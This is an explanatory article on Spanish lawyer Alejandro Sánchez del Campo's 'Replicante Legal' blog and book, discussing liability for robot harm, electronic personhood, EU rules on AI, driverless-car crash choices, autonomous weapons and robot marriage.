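# Alejandro Sánchez del Campo's "Replicante Legal": a Spanish lawyer on robots, AI and law

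## The lawyer, the blog and the 2016 book

Alejandro Sánchez del Campo Redonet is a Spanish lawyer who writes for the general public about the legal problems raised by robots, artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies. He blogs and posts under the name Replicante Legal ("legal replicant"). In 2016 Thomson Reuters Aranzadi, a law publisher, released his book *Reflexiones de un replicante legal*, whose subtitle translates as "the legal challenges of robotics and disruptive technologies". The book covers ordinary legal problems in a new setting, such as who pays when a machine injures someone, as well as subjects that sounded outlandish in 2016 and mostly still do, such as marriage between a person and a robot. European legislators have since passed laws on several of the book's subjects, so readers can now compare his answers with theirs.

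### A company lawyer who wrote for the public

Sánchez del Campo has a law degree from the University of Navarra and a master's in business legal advice from IE, a business school. He worked in the legal department of Telefónica, the Spanish telecommunications company, from 1995 to 2017, so he published the book while still a company lawyer. He then moved to his own digital law practice. These details come from Abogacía Española, the national body of the Spanish bar, which lists him as an author on its innovation blog. According to the same entry, he teaches postgraduate courses on intellectual property, audiovisual law and new technologies, has been co-president of the Madrid bar's section on law-firm management and innovation, and is academic director of Robotiuris, a congress on robots and law. Enatic, an association of Spanish technology lawyers, named him best digital jurist in 2016.

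Authors usually supply entries of this kind themselves, so this one is decent evidence for his posts and dates but rather weak on how much his colleagues listened to him.

Abogacía Española describes Replicante Legal as a website about the legal issues of robots, AI and disruptive technologies, edited by Sánchez del Campo, but gives no launch date. He uses the same name on Twitter. Hugo Martins interviewed him in Spanish for an audience of non-lawyers on the podcast *Laws and Chaos*, in an episode whose title includes both his real name and his Twitter handle. They discussed topics ranging from the legal classification of AI to killer robots.

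The artificial humans in Ridley Scott's film *Blade Runner* (1982) are called "replicants". Ríos Corbacho (2012), in an essay also titled *Blade Runner*, describes them as robots virtually identical to people, stronger and more agile than the engineers who designed them and at least as intelligent. A "legal replicant" is presumably a replicant trained in law. The name suits the subject because replicants would be a hard case for a law of robots. If nobody could tell a robot from a person, a lawyer would need some ground other than a visible difference to deny it a person's rights.

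Pontrandolfo (2017), in *Géneros divulgativos de la comunicación jurídica*, defines a law blog, or "blawg", as a regularly updated site where one or more authors, usually legal professionals, publish information and opinion about the law and readers can comment. Pontrandolfo collected 153 posts from ten leading Spanish law blogs, mixing the best-read posts with the most recent ones up to September 2015, and counted how many used each of a dozen devices for making law accessible to lay readers. Links were the most common, appearing in 76% of posts, followed by paraphrases of legal texts (75%), images (73%) and questions (69%). Only half of the posts included definitions.

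In one of Pontrandolfo's examples of paraphrase, a blogger discusses a Supreme Court judgment of November 2014 on a mayor who had knowingly made unlawful decisions. The blogger restates the mayor's excuses one at a time, in colloquial and slightly mocking Spanish, and after each one quotes the passage in which the court rejected it. A reader with no legal training can follow the whole case this way. The post also gives the blogger's opinion of the mayor. Personal opinions appeared in 55% of the posts, so readers of law blogs have to separate explanation from argument themselves.

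Sánchez del Campo was not alone in this. Jorge Morell, whom Abogacía Española lists as an author on the same page, writes Términos y Condiciones, one of the blogs in Pontrandolfo's sample.

### What the book covers

The book has 153 pages and fifteen chapters. In the prologue, Nieto Mengotti argues that where there is disruption there is law, since conflict is what jurists work with. Sánchez del Campo similarly writes that new technologies confront society with a new paradigm, and that lawyers "cannot (must not)" remain strangers to what is happening.

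The source for both remarks is *Recensión. Reflexiones de un replicante legal* (López Jiménez, 2019), a seven-page, chapter-by-chapter review of the book. The table also follows this review.

| Chapter | Subject | Cases and examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Machines that beat humans | Deep Blue at chess, Watson on a quiz show |
| 2 | Robots' legal status and liability for harm | Places to try out robots in Japan and South Korea |
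| 3 | Criminal law | Sweetie, an online decoy for child abusers |
| 4 | Work | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 5 | Privacy | Drones, wearable devices, implanted chips |
| 6 | Disruptive technologies | 3D printing, smart cities, driverless cars, bitcoin |
| 7 | Social robots | Pepper, a companion robot |
| 8 | Lethal autonomous weapons | A United Nations meeting in 2015 |
| 9 | Transhumanism and immortality | Wealthy donors to research against ageing |
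| 10 | Love and sex with robots | Marriage between humans and robots |
| 11 | Regulating new technology | The first Ford cars |
| 12 | Recommendations for legislators | RoboLaw, an EU-funded research project |
| 13 | Change in the legal profession | Innovation in the United States and Britain |
| 14 | Final reflections | |
| 15 | Time travel | *Back to the Future Part II* |

López Jiménez's review is useful for learning what the book contains but not for judging its quality. López Jiménez calls Sánchez del Campo's treatment of his topics "masterly" before summarizing chapter one, and never raises an objection. The book has fifteen chapters in 153 pages, or about ten pages each, and chapter six covers half a dozen technologies. At that length an author can pose a question and report what someone has proposed, but probably not much more.

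It is also sometimes hard to tell the book's views from the reviewer's, because López Jiménez often moves from reporting the book to commenting on the subject. The closing remarks about a future full of data processing without consent, for example, are not tied to any chapter. The review also calls Larry Ellison chief executive of Oracle, a post he left in 2014, and describes Sweetie, a computer-generated image of a girl, as a robot. Either error could be the book's or the reviewer's. Views that López Jiménez expressly credits to Sánchez del Campo are therefore safer to rely on than the rest.

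The first chapter introduces the subject with two victories by IBM computers. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, and Watson later won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Neither event raises much of a legal question, but they serve to persuade a sceptical reader, most likely another lawyer, that the machines deserve attention.

The privacy chapter is closer to his usual way of working. It starts from devices that were in the news: drones, domestic robots, Google's camera glasses, and the chips that Amal Graafstra and Kevin Warwick had put into their own bodies, some of them wired to the nervous system. The legal question is who owns the data these devices collect. López Jiménez reports no conclusive answer, only the observation that raw data yield little without the right software and hardware. The question was a good one, but the EU has since addressed it without making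 anyone the owner. Its Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of connected devices a right to obtain the data their devices generate.

Chapter six covers 3D printers, which let anyone with the right file make objects at home, including patented ones. It presents a proposal by Davis Doherty, writing at Harvard Law School, for a "Digital Millennium Patent Act", after the American statute that protects websites from copyright claims if they remove infringing material on request. Doherty also wanted an "Inventive Commons", a large public database of 3D designs that nobody could patent. The chapter ends with blockchain, the shared ledger behind bitcoin, and smart contracts, which are agreements that software carries out automatically. Sánchez del Campo is cautious about bitcoin because its price swings wildly and no central bank or government backs it.

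In chapter thirteen, Sánchez del Campo thinks it more than likely that the legal sector will change more in the next two decades than in the last two centuries. The advice that follows, which may be his or López Jiménez's, is that lawyers should get out of the legal world and talk to physicists, engineers, doctors and philosophers, and should work on their personal brand and online reputation. Sánchez del Campo more or less does this himself, as a company lawyer who blogs about robots under a name from science fiction.

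There is little evidence of how much of the book began as blog posts. The book's title contains the blog's name, and its subtitle matches Abogacía Española's description of the website's subject. The styles are also similar. López Jiménez praises the simplicity of the book's writing, and the chapters, as the review presents them, are full of questions and news stories, much like the posts Pontrandolfo studied. These similarities point to a single project, but they do not establish that any particular chapter first appeared online, and López Jiménez never mentions the blog.

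### The time-travel chapter

The last chapter, which follows the "final reflections", is about *Back to the Future Part II*, the 1989 film in which the teenager Marty McFly travels from 1985 to 21 October 2015 and finds flying skateboards and self-lacing shoes. The book came out just after that date, which may explain the choice. According to López Jiménez, Sánchez del Campo asks what would happen to patents, intellectual property, image rights and industrial designs if they originated in the future and someone carried them back in time.

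López Jiménez names these branches of law but does not give the answers. Even so, the ordinary rules are enough to show why the question is reasonable. The analysis that follows is not taken from Sánchez del Campo.

Suppose a traveller takes a flying skateboard back to 1985 and applies for a patent. An invention must be new, meaning that nothing available to the public before the filing date discloses it, and in 1985 the skateboard meets that requirement. The application should still fail, because the right to a patent belongs to the inventor and the traveller invented nothing. But the real inventor may be a child in 1985, with no invention yet and no reason to object. If the patent office grants the patent, it expires after twenty years, in 2005. When the real inventor applies, the traveller's published patent is thirty years old, so the skateboard is no longer new and the application fails.

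Copyright works differently because it arises when an author creates a work, with no filing needed. In the film, the villain, Biff, takes an almanac of sports results back to 1955 and gets rich by betting. This does not infringe copyright, which does not cover facts such as scores. If he reprinted the almanac, he would be copying protected text and layout, but its compilers have not yet written it in 1955, so it is hard to say who could sue him.

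Image rights, people's rights over the use of their likeness, apply most clearly to time travel. Someone who brought back footage of a middle-aged Marty and showed it in 1985 would be using the image of a person who already exists and can object, even if he does not look like that yet. The film led to a real dispute over image rights. Crispin Glover, who had played Marty's father in the first film, did not return for the second, and the producers made up another actor to resemble him. Glover sued over the use of his likeness, and the parties settled.

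For designs, the puzzle arises without time travel. A registered design protects a product's appearance and, like an invention, must be new when the owner files. Cinema audiences saw the self-lacing shoes in 1989, so the same look would not have been new if someone had tried to register it in 2015. The film would not defeat a patent on the lacing mechanism, because an earlier disclosure does that only if a skilled person could build the invention from it, and a film prop does not show how to build a motorised shoe.

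Lawyers can learn from the exercise, even though it is a joke. Patent law rests on the premise that events happen in the same order for everybody, which people don't notice until they read a story without it. The chapter on immortality works in a similar way. Legal systems everywhere are based on the assumption that people are born and die, and López Jiménez reports that rich donors are paying for research to end death. If the research succeeded, inheritance and any right that lasts for a person's lifetime would need rethinking.

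Using films this way is better for finding legal questions than for answering them, because the screenwriter decides the facts, such as what the skateboard does and who brought it. In a real case about a machine, the parties will dispute facts like these.

Most of the book deals with situations that challenge the assumption that a human being did the act. A robot here means a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them with some independence from the person who runs it. There is no sharp line between robots and older automatic machines, which are mainly simpler and need a more predictable setting. According to Telos, the magazine of Fundación Telefónica, the difference matters to lawyers because the most advanced systems adapt to circumstances, learn and may even modify their own code, and because any damage is the joint effect of software, hardware and the way people use them.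 That makes it hard to prove that any particular person was careless.

One way to address the difficulty is strict liability, a duty to pay for harm without proof that anyone was at fault. A book reviewed in Consorseguros' *La robótica y el derecho* (2018) recommends it for some cases involving robots but not for others. A more radical idea is to give robots legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name, which humans and companies already have.

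## Who pays when a robot causes harm, and whether a robot could be a legal person

Suppose a delivery company in Madrid uses small wheeled robots to carry parcels along the pavement. One firm built them and another wrote the navigation software, which adjusts to experience. Over several months one robot has learned that people step aside if it keeps moving, so it now brakes later. One afternoon an elderly woman does not step aside, and the robot knocks her down and breaks her hip. An employee of the delivery company is watching twenty robots on a screen and does not stop it.

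The pedestrian cannot sue the robot. Barrio Andrés (2024) explains in *Cuestiones actuales del Derecho de los robots* that current law treats all robots as movable goods. The only significant exception he finds is Saudi Arabia, which gave citizenship to a humanoid robot called Sophia in 2017. So she needs to find a person or a company to pay.

### What the pedestrian has to prove

Fault liability in Spain rests on article 1902 of the Civil Code, under which anyone who causes damage through fault or negligence must repair it. The pedestrian would have to prove her injury, a careless act or omission, and a causal link between the two. She can easily prove the injury, but carelessness is harder to prove because nobody decided that the robot should brake late. Santos González (2017) writes in *Regulación legal de la robótica y la inteligencia artificial* that the more intelligent robots become,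 the less they depend on their makers, owners and users. According to Barrio Andrés, lawyers have reached no consensus on who should answer when a robot injures someone through behaviour that it learned and nobody expected. The designer included the ability to learn because the robot needs it for complex tasks, and the operator may have had no warning.

Product liability is a form of strict liability, so the victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless. She must still prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused her injury. EU countries have had such rules since a 1985 directive, and the rules protect bystanders as well as buyers.

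| Possible payer | Under fault liability she must prove | Under product liability she must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Careless design, testing or warnings, and that this caused the injury | A defect in the robot, and that it caused the injury |
| Software supplier | Careless programming or updating, and that this caused the injury | A defect in the software, and that it caused the injury, if software counts as a product |
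| Owner (the delivery company) | Careless maintenance, supervision or staffing, and that this caused the injury | No claim, unless the company also imported the robot, sold it as its own or substantially changed it |
| User (the employee at the screen) | A real chance to stop the robot, and a careless failure to take it | No claim |
| Insurer | Whatever she must prove against the insured party | Whatever she must prove against the insured party |

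The employee is probably the wrong person to blame, though the most obvious one. Barrio Andrés uses Madeleine Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone", a human who takes the blame for a system they had no real control over. His example is a guard supervising a large number of surveillance robots. An employee watching twenty delivery robots is in much the same position, so the pedestrian would do better to argue that the company was careless to give one person twenty robots. She has a good case if the company's records show earlier near misses that it ignored, but she may not have one if they show nothing unusual.

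Under the 1985 rules, a maker is not liable if the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale, and this robot braked in good time when it left the factory. She can reply that the defect was there from the start, because a safe design would have limited how late the robot could learn to brake. That is a good reply, but to prove it she needs an expert and the robot's data, which the companies hold.

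The software supplier could also argue that its software was not a product under those rules. They define a product as a movable good, and lawyers have long disputed whether software on its own is one. The robot as a whole clearly is, so its maker is liable for defective software inside it. The dispute over software matters to the pedestrian mainly if the maker is bankrupt or out of reach.

Spanish law lets a victim claim directly from a liability insurer, but the insurer owes only what its client owes, and this right is no use if the person liable is uninsured. EU rules make insurance compulsory only for motor vehicles that can exceed 25 km/h, or 14 km/h if they weigh more than 25 kilograms, so they don't cover a robot that moves at walking pace.

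To decide who should pay, Barrio Andrés applies a standard economic test, which places liability on whoever can avoid the accident at the lowest cost to society. For fully autonomous vehicles, he thinks this is most plausibly the manufacturer, which chose the hardware and software and is best placed to decide how much testing to pay for. The same reasoning fits the delivery robot fairly well, although the delivery company decides which streets it uses and how many people monitor it.

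### What Sánchez del Campo says

López Jiménez calls the second chapter's discussion of damage detailed, but the only recommendation he reports is to create test zones where firms could try robots in real conditions without special permits. A maker might discover the late braking there before anyone got hurt, but the recommendation does not settle who pays the pedestrian.

Méndez Serrano (2024), of the University of Granada, cites *Replicante Legal* in *Derechos fundamentales y personalidad jurídica de los robots*. It is one of several works she cites for the point that the law can give personality to something other than a human being, as it already does with companies. She cites it again as an example of a position that is not "fanatical" about either option. So Sánchez del Campo seems to have regarded robot personality as legally possible without campaigning for or against it.

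A draft report for the European Parliament, dated 31 May 2016, still left open whether robots should count as natural persons, legal persons, animals or objects, or whether they needed a category of their own.

The chapter also discusses giving robots rights, by analogy with laws against mistreating animals. López Jiménez mentions the analogy without arguing for it, but Barrio Andrés gives an argument. People readily treat robots as if they were alive, and studies suggest that many people dislike seeing a humanoid robot harmed even when they know it is a machine. A legislature might respond by banning the "abuse" of robots, which would give people a duty not to harm them. The legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld paired every right with someone else's duty, so under his scheme robots would then have a right not to be harmed.

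The last step is weaker than it looks, because a law can forbid people to damage a listed building without giving the building a right. People owe that duty to the public. A ban on abusing robots could work the same way, especially if it were meant to discourage cruelty that might carry over to people and animals. Animals, unlike robots, can also suffer, and that is the difference that matters most here. If a passer-by kicks the delivery robot, the law already treats this as damage to the company's property, and it is hard to see what giving the robot a right would add.

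Sánchez del Campo relies on a difference of this kind in a later chapter, where he rejects marriage between humans and robots partly because today's robots have no consciousness. This is a reason to deny robots any right that exists for the holder's own sake, but it has less force against legal personality in general. Companies are not conscious either, and since 2022 Spanish law has recognised the legal personality of the Mar Menor, a saltwater lagoon. A lawyer can therefore accept everything he says about consciousness and still want robots to be legal persons for the purpose of paying damages.

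The animal analogy has another use that would help the pedestrian more, though López Jiménez does not report it. Under article 1905 of the Spanish Civil Code, whoever keeps or uses an animal is liable for the harm it does, even if it escapes and however careful they were, unless the cause was force majeure or the victim's own fault. A similar rule for robots would make the delivery company pay without any inquiry into how the robot learned to brake late, and it would not require giving the robot rights or legal personality.

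### The electronic person

The European Parliament adopted its resolution on robotics on 16 February 2017. In paragraph 59, it asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider several possible solutions when assessing the impact of future legislation. One of these, under letter (f), was to create a specific legal status for robots in the long run, so that at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could be "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they cause. The status might also apply where robots make autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties. Rojo Gallego-Burín (2020), in *Los fundamentos históricos del sistema jurídico versus la personalidad electrónica*, quotes the paragraph correctly but elsewhere says the Commission proposed the status. Parliament had only asked the Commission to study it, and the Commission never proposed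 it.

The case for making a robot a legal person is that the victim would know whom to claim from. The maker, the owner and perhaps the user would pay into a fund or an insurance policy attached to the robot. The pedestrian would note the robot's registration number and claim against the robot, and the companies could argue among themselves about whose mistake it was. Barrio Andrés defends a status of this kind as a useful fiction. He points out that the law treats a company as a person, though nobody believes it is alive, because it is useful for a company to do business in its own name and for its shareholders to have limited liability. He also thinks that some victims may struggle to get compensation without such a status.

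But this argument depends mostly on the fund, which could exist without making the robot a legal person. The same paragraph of the resolution listed compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a registration number linking each robot to its fund as options separate from electronic personality. Making the robot a legal person also would not settle whether the pedestrian has to prove fault. If she did, she would have to show that the robot was negligent, and it is unclear what that would mean. If she did not, the legislature would have adopted strict liability, which it could impose on the owner just as easily. According to *Nuevos desafíos del derecho privado*, almost everyone in France opposed the proposal, and the most convincing legal objection was that it would be useless. An insurer pays in the end, whether it insures the robot as a person or the owner of the robot as a thing.

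Legal personality would make a real difference by limiting liability, which is also its main danger. Suppose the robot's fund holds €50,000 and the pedestrian's losses come to €200,000. If only the robot is liable, she loses €150,000 and the maker loses nothing beyond its contribution. If she can still sue the maker for the rest, she must again prove a defect. Companies create the same risk for their creditors, but the people who run them can lose money or their jobs when things go wrong. A robot has no such reason to be careful unless someone programs one into it.

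Rojo Gallego-Burín offers a historical comparison that also counts against the need for legal personality. Roman law classed slaves as things without legal capacity, although everyone knew that they could reason and act. When a slave injured someone, the victim sued the owner, who could either pay compensation or hand over the slave. An owner who had known what the slave was doing lost that choice and was liable in full. The comparison is limited because slaves were people, and the law wronged them by denying it. But it shows that a legal system can assign liability for harm done by something that acts on its own and has no legal personality. A modern version would have to leave out the option of handing over the robot, since that would be poor compensation for an injury such as a broken hip.

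Other critics object that there is nobody inside a robot to be a person. In a study for the Parliament's own legal affairs committee, which Méndez Serrano quotes at length, Nathalie Nevejans wrote that a robot could not take part in legal life without a human being hidden behind it, and that supporters of robot personality had taken their idea of robots from science fiction. More than two hundred European experts later signed an open letter to the Commission opposing robot personality. Pérez García (2026), in *Personalidad jurídica e inteligencia artificial*, makes the philosophical argument that the personality legislation creates depends on natural persons for its existence. This is true of companies, which have members and directors, but it is less clear why it should stop a legislature from creating a fund in a robot's name. The objection is therefore stronger against treating robots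 as moral subjects than against the narrower device in letter (f).

Méndez Serrano's criticism is more practical. She writes that the idea scandalised her at first, but the arguments for it came to seem reasonable, and she now has no doubt that the law could make a robot a legal person. She asks what purpose this would serve. Article 1902 dates from a rural Spain with few machines, and the courts have kept it useful by adjusting the standard of care and the burden of proof. She argues that if companies knew they would be liable even for what their systems learn on their own, they would design, advertise and sell those systems differently. Making the system itself liable would remove that pressure, and she suspects that some supporters favour the idea for this reason.

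Some of her supporting material has aged badly. She relies on experts who say that AI has achieved nothing worth calling intelligent, and she repeats a 2023 complaint that ChatGPT could not work out that an even number cannot be prime, which is itself wrong because two is prime. But her legal argument does not depend on any of this, because however capable the delivery robot becomes, one company will still have built it and another will still be earning money from it.

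The Parliament eventually adopted the same view. In its resolution of 20 October 2020 on civil liability for AI, it stated that harm involving an AI system almost always results from someone having built, deployed or interfered with it, so there was no need to give such systems legal personality. It instead recommended strict liability for the operators of high-risk systems. *Personalidad jurídica e Inteligencia Artificial* (2025) describes personality as an option that EU law has ruled out for now, although, according to its English abstract, rapid progress in robotics could revive it before long.

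### The delivery robot under the new rules

The EU has since focused mostly on product liability. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive replaces the 1985 rules for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and removes several of the pedestrian's difficulties.

Software now counts as a product whether it comes inside a machine or separately, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a business. The injured person can therefore claim against the software supplier as well as the maker. If the maker is outside the EU, she can claim against the importer. A court deciding whether the robot was defective must consider the effect of the robot's ability to keep learning after sale. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it does. The maker can no longer escape liability by showing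 that the defect appeared after sale if the cause was software or updates under its control.

The directive also helps her with evidence. Once she has made a plausible case, the court can order the companies to disclose what they know, including the robot's braking data. If they refuse, the court presumes that the robot was defective. If they comply but the complexity of the technology still makes her case excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume that the robot was defective, or that the defect caused her injury, if she shows that this is likely. The companies can rebut these presumptions. The maker can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law excludes that defence. The defence looks weak here, because it is fairly predictable that a robot will learn to push through crowds if doing so saves it time.

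If two identical robots were sold in November 2026 and January 2027, an injured pedestrian's rights would depend on which one hit her. If it was the older one, her lawyer could argue that the new directive still applies, because the preamble treats a product as newly marketed when an update or continuous learning has substantially modified it. The courts will have to decide how much a robot must learn before the modification is substantial.

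Spain has until the same date, 9 December 2026, to write the directive into national law. A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so if Spain is late, the pedestrian will have to sue under the 2007 consumer statute, which contains the Spanish version of the 1985 rules. Judges must interpret that statute in line with the new directive as far as the statute's wording allows. If she still loses money because of the delay, she may have a claim against the Spanish state.

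Her claims against the delivery company and its employee have not become easier. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for cases based on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's behaviour. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Article 1902 and its equivalents in other countries therefore still govern claims based on fault.

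If the robot learned to brake late, the pedestrian's best claim is against the maker and the software supplier, and it is a strong one under the new rules. But if the robot was as safe as anyone could expect and hit her because she stepped backwards into its path, there would be no defect and perhaps no carelessness, and she would bear the cost herself. Strict liability for the operator could cover that case. Méndez Serrano suggests returning to the Parliament's 2020 proposal on this point, which would help the pedestrian only if pavement robots counted as high-risk.

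## Driverless cars, autonomous weapons, companion robots and work

The law on the delivery robot matters once somebody is hurt. Engineers must also decide in advance how a driverless car will behave in an unavoidable crash. In the sixth chapter of his book, Sánchez del Campo asks what they should choose.

### The car and the school bus

In López Jiménez's account, the chapter considers what a driverless car carrying one person should do when it is about to hit a school bus full of children. The algorithm could save as many lives as possible, or it could take account of who the people are. López Jiménez doesn't report whether Sánchez del Campo thinks the car should sacrifice its occupant or the children.

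The problem comes from a philosophers' example that Pardo (2018) retold for newspaper readers in *La ética del robot*. A tram driver whose brakes have failed can carry straight on and kill five workmen, or turn onto another track and kill one. Unlike the driver, who has to choose on the spot, a carmaker chooses months ahead and may be choosing to kill its own customer.

If the car is programmed to save the most lives, the occupant dies, whether or not the others are children. A rule based on who the people are could also sacrifice the occupant, because children have longer to live, or protect the occupant, because the maker owes something to the person who bought the car. Such a rule could also favour a surgeon over a burglar, which few legislators would want to defend. Saving the most lives creates a commercial problem, because in surveys that Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues published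 in 2016, people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives but preferred to buy one that would protect its passengers.

The main objection is that cars will hardly ever face this choice, and the bus is a poor example of it. If a 1.5-tonne car travelling at 50 km/h runs into a stationary 12-tonne bus and the two lock together, the bus gains less than 6 km/h while the car loses more than 44. The person in the car is in the most danger, and hard braking would help protect both them and the children.

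Pedestrians make a better example, but the car still has only probabilities to work with. Suppose that staying on course gives each of four pedestrians a 20% chance of dying, and swerving into a wall gives the occupant a 60% chance. Swerving then causes fewer expected deaths, 0.6 compared with 0.8. If the pedestrians' risk is really 10%, staying on course causes fewer, 0.4 compared with 0.6. A car probably couldn't tell 10% from 20% in half a second. The more realistic version of the question concerns ordinary driving, such as how much room a car should leave a cyclist when that means moving closer to an oncoming lorry.

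The EU has answered part of what he asked. As adopted, its 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles forbids software to weigh people by their personal characteristics when a risk to life is unavoidable. It also forbids makers to put the safety of people inside the vehicle above that of people outside. So the children's age cannot count, nor can the fact that the occupant paid for the car. Neither rule forbids choosing by the number of lives at risk. The European Commission's *Reglamento de Ejecución (UE) 2026/481 de la Comisión* (2026) amended the regulation in March 2026.

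Approving a vehicle does not settle whether it may drive itself on a Spanish road, and Spain is behind on that question. The *Ley de Movilidad Sostenible* (BOE, 2025) has a chapter on automated vehicles, and companies can test them with permission. But on 24 November 2026 the carmakers' association ANFAC was still asking the government to speed up changes to the traffic code so that driverless cars could operate commercially, according to Fuentes's *El coche autónomo pide paso en España* (2026). A draft decree, *Real Decreto XXX/YYY, de XX de YY, por el que se modifican* (2024), would amend the code for automated driving and repeats the official ambition to make Spain a test laboratory for such cars. The traffic authority's list of rules in preparation, *Normativa en elaboración* (DGT), includes a decree with almost the same title. The government did reform the code in June 2026, but DGT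 (2026) describes the purpose as protecting pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users.

For now, most Spanish drivers cannot leave the decision to the car. According to ESdiario's *El coche autónomo ya está preparado para circular, queda despejar el camino* (2026), 79% of models on sale in Spain have level 2 automation, in which the car steers and brakes but the driver must keep watching. Another 11% have level 3, in which the driver may look away until the system signals them to take over.

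### Autonomous weapons

Lethal autonomous weapons are generally understood as weapons that could identify and attack a target without human supervision. In summarizing chapter eight, López Jiménez writes that because these weapons already exist, the central issue is how to regulate them rather than whether to allow them, but does not expressly credit this view to Sánchez del Campo.

The account also gets a date wrong. It says that a UN group debated these weapons in May 2015, reached no firm conclusions and resolved to meet again in some years' time. According to UN Geneva's *States Parties to Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons Conclude Discussions* (2015), the experts met from 13 to 17 April 2015. Their first meeting was in May 2014, and Wareham (2014) described it in *Report on Activities* for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Records from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, show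 that the next meeting took place in April 2016, although the review might lead a reader to think the diplomats had shelved the subject.

The fact that a weapon already exists is a weak reason not to ban it. Armies had already laid tens of millions of anti-personnel mines when most states agreed to ban them in 1997. Bans do not always last, and five countries bordering Russia have since left that treaty, but doubts about whether states will comply would count against regulation too.

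The case for a ban on autonomous weapons rests largely on the point made in the title of Stanciuc (2026), *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. If an autonomous drone mistakes an ambulance for an army truck and destroys it, it may be hard to convict anyone of a war crime, because a court generally has to find that the person intended the attack on a protected target or knew what would happen. The commander who launched the drone and the programmer both expected it to hit army trucks. A legislature can make a company pay for a delivery robot's mistakes without proof of fault, but it cannot sensibly allow someone to be imprisoned without such proof.

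Supporters of regulation can reply that the rules should keep a commander responsible by limiting where a weapon operates, for how long and against what kinds of target, and by forbidding anyone to launch a weapon whose behaviour they cannot predict. They can add that warships carry guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a human would be too slow, and that a blanket ban might prohibit these. This is a good reply, but a rule against unpredictable weapons is itself a ban on some weapons, so the choice between banning and regulating is less stark than it sounds in the review.

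States came close to agreeing on a mixture of the two in November 2026, at the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty under which the experts had met. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries proposed negotiating rules on weapons that kill without human control or accountability. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a detailed account of how the text changed on the last night, though it appeared in a newsletter of Lex International, an advocacy group whose founder criticised the result. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become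 "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the states therefore agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement, while conceding that it might be seen as falling short.

In 2016, regulation looked like the realistic option because the major military powers would never accept a ban. Ten years later, Russia would not accept a promise to negotiate, so regulation seems about as hard to get as a ban, at least in Geneva. Willing states could write a treaty elsewhere, as they did with mines, but the countries with the most advanced weapons probably wouldn't join.

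The book's chapter on criminal law describes drones that break up crowds and violent strikes with rubber bullets and pepper spray. The convention deals with armed conflict, so it would not cover them. Limits on police drones would have to come from national and human rights law.

### Companion robots and marriage

Pepper is a humanoid robot that the Japanese telecommunications company SoftBank put in its shops. Its makers designed it to detect people's emotions, learn from interacting with them and become an emotional companion. The seventh chapter raises a question from the Danish Council of Ethics about whether it is acceptable to design such robots so that certain people believe the machines have feelings.

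López Jiménez reports no answer from Sánchez del Campo to this either. The review suggests that perhaps we should leave children and old people in the care of such robots, because there are too few doctors to look after them. This argument is weak because a shortage of doctors might justify a robot that reminds patients to take their pills, but it doesn't explain why the robot should seem fond of them.

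A widow with dementia might believe that her robot misses her when she goes out. The belief gives her real comfort, and nobody objects to soothing a patient with a doll. Unlike a doll, however, the robot can adjust its behaviour to deepen her attachment while a company charges her a monthly fee. The company can also end the relationship; SoftBank, for example, stopped making its Pepper robot in 2020. The chapter mentions a code of ethics from academics at the University of Notre Dame, which says that robots that deal with people should behave predictably and respect privacy, but a robot could do both and still mislead her into thinking that it misses her.

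The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, now covers part of this. Since August 2026, providers have had to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. The Act also bans systems that exploit a person's age or disability to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm, but it does not ban simulated affection as such. The widow may know that Pepper is a machine and still think that it loves her, a belief that a label would not correct.

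Chapter ten discusses marriage between humans and robots. Gary Marchant, a professor at Arizona State University, argues that the law should allow it because people have the right to choose whom they marry, even if they choose a robot. Sánchez del Campo replies that this takes things to extremes. He sees no sense in considering marital or sexual rights of any kind, given today's robots' level of autonomy and capacity to learn and, above all, their lack of consciousness.

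The reply does not fully answer Marchant's argument, which claims a right for the human, who is certainly conscious. People have rights over many unconscious things, including the robots they own. If Sánchez del Campo means only that a robot has no interest in being married, Marchant could agree without giving up the argument.

The reply works only if we also assume that marriage requires two people who can each agree to it. Under Article 45 of Spain's Civil Code, there is no marriage without matrimonial consent, and consent means little unless the person giving it understands the commitment and could have refused. A robot that says "I do" because its owner chose that setting has not consented. Spouses also owe each other duties such as fidelity and mutual help, and it would be odd to owe these to something one could sell. On this reading, the objection to robot marriage is quite strong,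 but consciousness matters only because consent seems to require it.

Marchant could respond that legislatures define marriage and have changed the definition before, as Spain did in 2005 when it opened marriage to same-sex couples. That reform changed who could marry whom, but both spouses still had to consent. A legal status for a person and a machine would be something new, and the practical benefits people might want from it, such as leaving money for the robot's upkeep, are available without marriage.

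Sánchez del Campo's reply also covers only robots as they are "at this moment", and he does not say how anyone would find out that this had changed. Pepper's successors will be better at seeming to have feelings whether or not they have any, so their behaviour will be poor evidence of feelings. If a robot did become conscious, there would be more urgent problems than marriage. A company would have built a being that wanted to marry its customer, and the customer would own it, which makes its consent look more doubtful.

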